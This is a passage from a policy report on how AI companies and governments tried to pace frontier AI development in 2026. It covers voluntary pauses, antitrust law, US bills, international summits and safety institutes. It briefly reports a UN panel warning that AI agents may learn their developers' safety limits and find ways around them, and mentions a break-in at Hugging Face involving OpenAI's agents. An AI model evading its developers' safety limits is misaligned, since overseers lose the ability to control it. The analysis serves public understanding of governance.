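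Every company in the table acted alone. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake, but he acknowledged that the AI companies had no such rule. He also listed less flattering explanations for the pauses, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to limit spending before a share listing.

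In one case a rival did respond, when OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's 12 September commitment to embedded evaluators. Both companies gave up some secrecy, but the commitment didn't require either to slow down. None of the training pauses lasted long enough to show what a company would do if a rival visibly overtook it while it waited.

### What kept going

OpenAI said on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first call for pacing. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, initially with restricted access. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on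 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and said they were better at coding and reasoning, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

The companies mostly restricted what customers could do with new models or delayed training that would have brought in revenue later. They gave up much less immediate revenue. Tech Trenches criticizes Anthropic for this, and the criticism is partly fair, but Anthropic did postpone the general release of some advanced models in November. It also limited internal use of one model while testing continued.

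Anthropic announced other measures along with the delay on 30 November. It is transferring more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

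Reassigning engineers to secure servers may slow Anthropic down more than delaying a training run. A run that starts six weeks late can still benefit from what researchers learned in the meantime, but engineers who spend those weeks on security aren't making the next model more capable.

The 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor applies only to Anthropic. If the company trained a frontier-advancing model every two months, the wait would be in effect a little under a quarter of the time. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so dropping it wouldn't break a promise.

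Meta and xAI have done less in public. On 10 August, while OpenAI was tightening its controls, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, which it can't take back from people who have downloaded it. Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a different Muse model in September, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about the September essay, but xAI had released Grok 4.6 a month earlier and has announced no pause. In the summer of 2025, an expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute gave both companies a D for safety. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

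The pressure to keep selling is likely to grow. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the most any company has ever raised in a public offering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may legally weigh a public purpose against profit, but its shareholders can still sell if they dislike the result. Listing also makes some claims more believable because, as Tech Trenches points out, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is a good reason to think that Anthropic really did delay something.

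### What the companies do together

The oldest joint arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its members share information about risks, which puts it at step 2 on the six-step scale. xAI is the only major frontier laboratory outside the forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, and no start-ups are members.

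Even sharing information has been difficult. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that competition law had made its members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all publicly described distillation campaigns by Chinese laboratories. If rivals can't talk about stopping copying, which they all want to do, they are unlikely to agree on a delay that costs them money.

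The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would go further. It grew out of the essay Hassabis published in July, in which he proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that polices American brokers under government supervision. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, the law would require every frontier model sold in the United States to pass them. Most of the board would be independent. Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of 2026. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea, while Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

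OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the planned standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). By then its government backing was in doubt. A draft executive order that would have provided federal oversight failed to win enough support within the administration, so the three companies decided to proceed without it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had explained how it would enforce its standards, and in early December there was still no public sign of a launch.

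This takes away much of what makes FINRA effective. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. But an AI company could leave the new authority if it disliked the verdict on its model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of such a body would depend on design choices like these.

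The White House accord of 29 September has a broader membership at the frontier, because Meta and xAI signed it along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text is one page long and describes four layers of control:

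1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and no court can enforce it. It provides no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the board committee would have to ensure they were fixed, but the company could keep training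 and selling the model in the meantime.

The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission has long sued companies for deceiving customers with promises they didn't keep, most often about privacy. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored its auditor could face a similar case, if the commission chose to bring one.

### When slowing down together is illegal

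A company can delay its own model without breaking competition law, but if it agrees on the delay with a rival, it may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

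An agreement to hold back new models could look like a limit on output. Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The AI companies would have to make an argument much like the society's.

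Antitrust enforcers also have reason to distrust agreements that sound public-spirited. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a pact on pollution research to keep any of them from installing cleaner technology before the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An AI pact could go wrong in the same way if companies agreed not to adopt an expensive safeguard until all were ready.

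The penalties help explain why company lawyers are so careful. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years in criminal cases, and customers who prove they were harmed can recover three times their losses. The Federal Trade Commission sometimes treats an invitation to collude as unlawful, even if the rival never accepts it. Tech Trenches describes a pledge Anthropic made in June to slow down only if every rival did too. A hostile lawyer could call that an invitation to collude, though the commission's cases have mostly concerned prices.

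The government can still impose a limit. If Congress ordered every laboratory to wait 60 days, the laboratories would comply without agreeing to anything among themselves. They may also lobby together for such a law.

### The exemption in the Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July that would protect some of this cooperation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

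- theft, copying or weaponization of AI by a hostile country such as China;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates one of them or benefits a hostile country.

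Companies could share information about these risks and help one another reduce them. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI.

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would use a new model for AI research for 60 days. Under the bill, they could begin as soon as they sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, without needing approval. If a customer sued, the companies would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. Any other purpose could account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement. They could lose their protection if emails showed executives welcoming the savings on computing power.

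The department could ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies failed that test, or if it could show that the delay would probably increase the listed risks overall. An administration that thought slowing down would help China could try to use the second ground. The public might never hear of the agreement, since the bill would keep the companies' notices confidential. The bill would make a joint slowdown legal but wouldn't punish a company that joined one and then cheated.

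European law would still apply. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust, even though the companies hadn't fixed prices.

Just Security's article makes the fullest case for the bill. Its writers had an interest in it, since they developed an earlier version of the idea through the Law Reform Institute and advised the sponsors. They argue that technical staff sometimes need to warn a rival within days, while the official procedures for getting advice on competition law often take months. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which made lawyers even more cautious. The writers also say that several companies might be willing to give the government more than the 30 days it currently asks for to examine a new model, but that each would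 lose ground by doing so alone, so they would have to coordinate.

There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that sharing information about cyber threats was normally lawful. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. But that law protects exchanging warnings and helping with defense, and letting competitors agree to postpone their products is a much larger step.

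For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust specialists, and most of those who answered opposed an exemption from antitrust law. Many would accept guidance from the authorities, including quick answers to companies that submit a specific plan. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. This suggests the planned Standards Authority might not need an exemption if it set tests instead of release dates.

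Supporters of the bill point out that guidance doesn't protect a company from private lawsuits or state law. Guidance would probably be enough for exchanging warnings, where the legal danger is modest, but cautious lawyers would still want a statute for an agreed delay.

Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver has also led critics to accuse the companies of wanting to shut out competitors. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned the request, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

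The bill's sponsors present it mainly as a way to beat China. In a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Banks calls AI a race that "America can't afford to lose" and says the bill would protect the country's technological edge. Yet the same bill permits American companies to agree to stop training. This framing may help the bill pass, but it would be a weak basis for a long slowdown, which the sponsors themselves might oppose.

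Competition law is a plausible reason why the laboratories haven't agreed on a joint delay. It can't explain why a company releases a model it considers dangerous or refuses evaluators the access it promised, because a company can lawfully withhold a model or grant access on its own. The Just Security article acknowledges that rivalry among the companies and among their leaders is also an obstacle. If Congress passed the exemption and nobody notified the Justice Department under it, that would suggest competition law had never been the main obstacle.

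### Where the federal bills stand

Senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but there is no public sign that they succeeded. The other main proposals would regulate the companies directly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of them.

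| Proposal | What it would do | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Require audits; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut down advanced systems | Introduced on 23 July |
| Great American AI Act | Require safety reports before release, incident reports and licensed auditors; override some state laws | Proposed |
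| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Permanently forbid developing or releasing it | Announced on 3 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have the federal standards institute develop ways to track and control agents | Announced on 9 September |
| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Require reasonable precautions; send government auditors to test models | Under negotiation in September |

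The Frontier Act comes closest to the power Amodei wants governments to have, because it would cover development as well as release. The Senate negotiators considered giving the courts a role if the government tried to block a release, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished Reuters report. They hadn't decided how much power the government should have, and it was unclear which precautions would count as reasonable.

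The Great American AI Act would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the fine would be $1 million per violation. That is less than 18 hours of revenue for any company the bill covers. If releasing a model a month early brought in $50 million, a $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision, unless the government could count many violations or also stop the release. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, objects that the bill would prevent states from passing their own safeguards.

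None of these proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Some states have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A company that changes its safety framework in California must therefore do so publicly, but it may still weaken the framework.

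Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The Democrats' midterm victory may improve the chances of stricter rules. But Trump said in September that existing powers were sufficient, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

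## Do commitments among many states hold?

While Congress debates its bills, other governments have spent three years making promises to one another about AI. Most of them have no frontier developer to restrain, so a pledge to handle frontier models carefully requires almost nothing of Kenya or Iceland. A declaration is therefore better judged by whether anyone had to change anything after signing than by how many signed.

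### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more summits followed. Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Chinese officials didn't attend the second day, when a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before release, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

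| Summit | Who signed the main texts | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China | Safety, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States, Britain | Access, sustainability and investment |
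| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Growth, adoption and help for poorer countries |

The governments carried out the parts of the Bletchley deal that needed only meetings and research. They held the follow-up summits, the promised scientific report appeared, and Britain's new institute tested several models before release.

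States dropped the more demanding promise they made in Seoul. Ministers there wanted to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, for example because the model could help terrorists build a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contained no such thresholds, which left the companies that made pledges in Seoul to set their own.

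The two governments that refused to sign the statement in Paris had nearly opposite complaints. Britain thought it lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. The American delegation warned against excessive regulation. A tougher text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would have made the United States even less willing.

The United States resumed its support in New Delhi, signing the summit's declaration even though its delegate, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could sign because the declaration was voluntary and mostly concerned spreading AI's benefits, which left little for it to object to.

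### Government testers under new names

The most practical result of Bletchley was a set of government institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU formed a network of these institutes. China is not a member.

In the network's joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model. Early rounds showed that small differences in method could change the scores, and later rounds covered AI agents and more languages. An agreement that relied on tests would need this work, because if two governments got different scores from one model, its developer could dispute whichever result it disliked. So far the exercises have used models that were already public, so no company has had to wait for the results before releasing a model.

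Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and told it not to work on bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain coordinates the international network of these institutes, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) from DSIT, then Britain's technology department.

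None of the three names includes "safety" any more, but the British institute still works on the risk of losing control of AI. In a letter of 30 November 2026, it told the government that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The American change seems to go deeper, because the American institute's small budget limits what it can test.

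Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 made other countries keen to learn from the institute. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported later that year that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If that is right, the best-funded government tester in the network depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, including Anthropic, which campaigns for mandatory testing.

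### Two scientific panels

The report promised at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 30 countries nominate experts to it. It summarises evidence but does not recommend policies. The United States supported the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to endorse the second, in February 2026, according to Bengio.

In September 2024, members of the United Nations adopted a Global Digital Compact that committed them to "enhance the international governance" of AI (The Irish Times, *A global pact to keep AI in check*, 2024). The compact led to a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The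 US government called the panel an overreach. The Dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs, so governments can attend without agreeing to anything.

The panel responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in, publishing a report on 21 September that warned that agents may come to understand their developers' safety limits and find ways around them. The report didn't predict a serious loss of control. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, it recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on the tools agents can use and a way to cut them off.

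Such reports are not binding, but they could still affect the race if they convinced both sides that the danger is real. That is less likely if the government with the most advanced laboratories disowns them.

In The Irish Times, Thorsten Jelinek, a specialist in digital governance, went a little further and suggested that rivals tell each other what their most capable models can do without revealing the models themselves. His example was the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft photograph their territory. However, the United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

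### Rules with legal force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU and Israel were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan signed later. Countries that ratify it must make sure AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country may apply the treaty's rules to private companies or address the risks from their AI in some other way. The treaty does not cover national defense.

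The treaty would affect a foreign developer only if a country where the developer does business changed its own law. It has no court and imposes no fines. A British minister reassured the House of Lords that the treaty creates no new human rights obligations and leaves countries broad discretion, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect and received none in its first year.

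The EU's AI Act is much stricter. Since August 2025, any company that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers based outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

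The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under the Great American AI Act. The Commission is not known to have fined any of these developers yet, but it has had the power for only four months, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

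Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the Act applies to both. The Act, like China's rules on generative AI, would probably not cover an unreleased model that a company used only to design the next one.

### Military AI

Governments have been less willing to accept rules on military AI. More than 50 states supported a 2023 American declaration on its responsible use, but China and Russia did not. A separate series of conferences began that year in The Hague, where both the United States and China backed a general call to action. China declined to endorse the follow-up document in Seoul in 2024. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed that year's document, and the United States and China were not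 among them.

Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have gone on for over a decade, but no treaty is in force. The talks work by consensus, so any one military power can block a treaty. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have voted for progress, but the countries most likely to build such weapons can ignore those votes.

### Two promises in three weeks

In early September 2026, American officials asked the Group of 20 (G20) large economies to endorse the Carolina Principles, which call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators for it. Every member agreed, including China and Russia, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles are non-binding, and G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally in Miami in December.

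On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", with 22 signatories. They wanted mandatory tests before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. They named no thresholds and didn't ask for a slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would like something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Greek news site Enikos.

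The leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey signed the call, as did the president of the European Commission, according to Infobae's *Más de 20 países piden ante la ONU crear una institución internacional* (2026). All five countries and the EU belong to the G20. Within three weeks, their governments had backed one text opposing new AI regulators and another in favor of considering a new international regulator. The two texts are technically compatible, since the first mainly concerns domestic regulators and the second only asks countries to explore an idea. But signing them probably required little of these governments.

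The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join the call, according to La Nación's *Líderes mundiales impulsan medidas de seguridad para la IA*. Two days later France convened the UN Security Council to hear from Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. The council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024 without adopting any limits on it.

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already bans those weapons however a country makes them, so a new pledge would be useful mainly if it added the inspections the convention lacks. Delangue raised a complication for common standards, saying that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend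 itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted.

Kratsios told the council to share best practices instead of building "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but he proposed no limits on Chinese developers in the remarks reported. The United States and China both hold vetoes, so the council can't bind either against its will.

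### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the UN in September that he wanted to be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles for frontier AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). That ambition may explain why Britain hadn't signed the Nordic call. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was near a dangerous tipping point, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails:

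- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

None of these restricts how capable a model may become or how fast. The second and third would be useful if they were compulsory, and they overlap with what Amodei wants in American law. The first is a goal, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for much more capable systems, as AISI made clear in a letter the same day. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before Miami.

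The G20 leaders would sign the compact in Manchester in November 2027, but Burnham told the committee that this would be too late to agree safeguards. According to a Politico report relayed by Enikos, he and his team were still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them, and the Miami summit isn't expected to have a separate session on AI. Some British officials plan to begin with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and leave until later a formal agreement, which they expect the United States, China or both to resist.

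A White House official had already said in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Neither the United States nor China seems to have replied to the compact itself. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had said in September that he would be encouraged to see Britain's presidency take up the work.

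The companies have been friendlier. On 4 December executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia came to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented ten principles for responsible AI, including that humans must always be in control. The principles are easy for companies to support because they aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

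### What the signatures have cost

The table places each arrangement on the six-step scale. It leaves out the Carolina Principles, because they restrain regulators instead of developers.

| Arrangement | Step | Cost to those who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | 1, talking | None that anyone can point to |
| Institute network | 2, sharing information, with some work toward 3 | Staff and budgets |
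| The two scientific panels | 2 | Experts' time |
| UN Dialogue and Security Council briefings | 1 | None |
| Council of Europe convention | 3, common standards | Little so far |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 3, with the penalties of step 6 | Compliance work and the risk of large fines |
| Declarations on military AI | Mostly 3 | No known weapon given up |
| Nordic call for control | 1 | None |
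| Manchester Compact | Aims at 3, with outside checks | Not yet agreed |

The EU rules are the clear exception, and most of their burden falls on American companies, whose government didn't agree to them. European governments bear some of it too, since their own developers must comply and Washington objects to the rules. We can't tell whether the other commitments would hold under pressure, because they have faced so little.

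In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" on AI to be in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Weeks before that deadline, governments still hadn't agreed on what the lines should be.

### What the other states could withhold

Governments that don't build frontier models still control things the leading developers need. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, argued in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that a country gains leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner". Taiwan already fills that role by supplying chips, South Korea by supplying memory, and the Netherlands by supplying ASML's chipmaking machines, which depend on German optics.

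But these forms of leverage are hard to use. If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, the chips already in American data centers would keep running, and the shortage would take many months to have an effect. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage over the company. The Netherlands has mainly used its position to support American policy, keeping the best machines from China since 2019. It may be less willing in future, since The National reports Dutch opposition to a new American measure against chip sales to China. But the Dutch want to sell more machines, which wouldn't slow anyone's AI development.

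Taiwan has the most leverage of all, but it has no seat in the UN or the G20 and relies on the United States for its defense. South Korea also relies on American protection.

Using leverage also invites retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control.

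Access to customers is easier to use as leverage. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its profit in Europe. It would accept European testing rules that cost it 2% of its profit, but if Europe demanded a worldwide delay that cost it 25%, it would do better to leave. A bloc that also included Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea might account for 40% of its profit, in which case it would do better to accept the delay. This is the best argument for a bloc, but it assumes that the developer cares mostly about profit and that voters in the bloc would accept losing the best AI tools if the developer left.

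Data-center sites and researchers give states less leverage. Malaysia and the Gulf states can refuse to host new data centers, but most of the known computing power in large AI clusters is in the United States. Governments can offer researchers money to come home, but China has found that most of them still stay abroad.

Middle-sized countries have built a treaty without the great powers before. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines. In 2025, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they feared a Russian invasion. The treaty had held for years in countries that saw little need for mines, and the first members to leave all border Russia. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have since signed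 the call for control of frontier AI.
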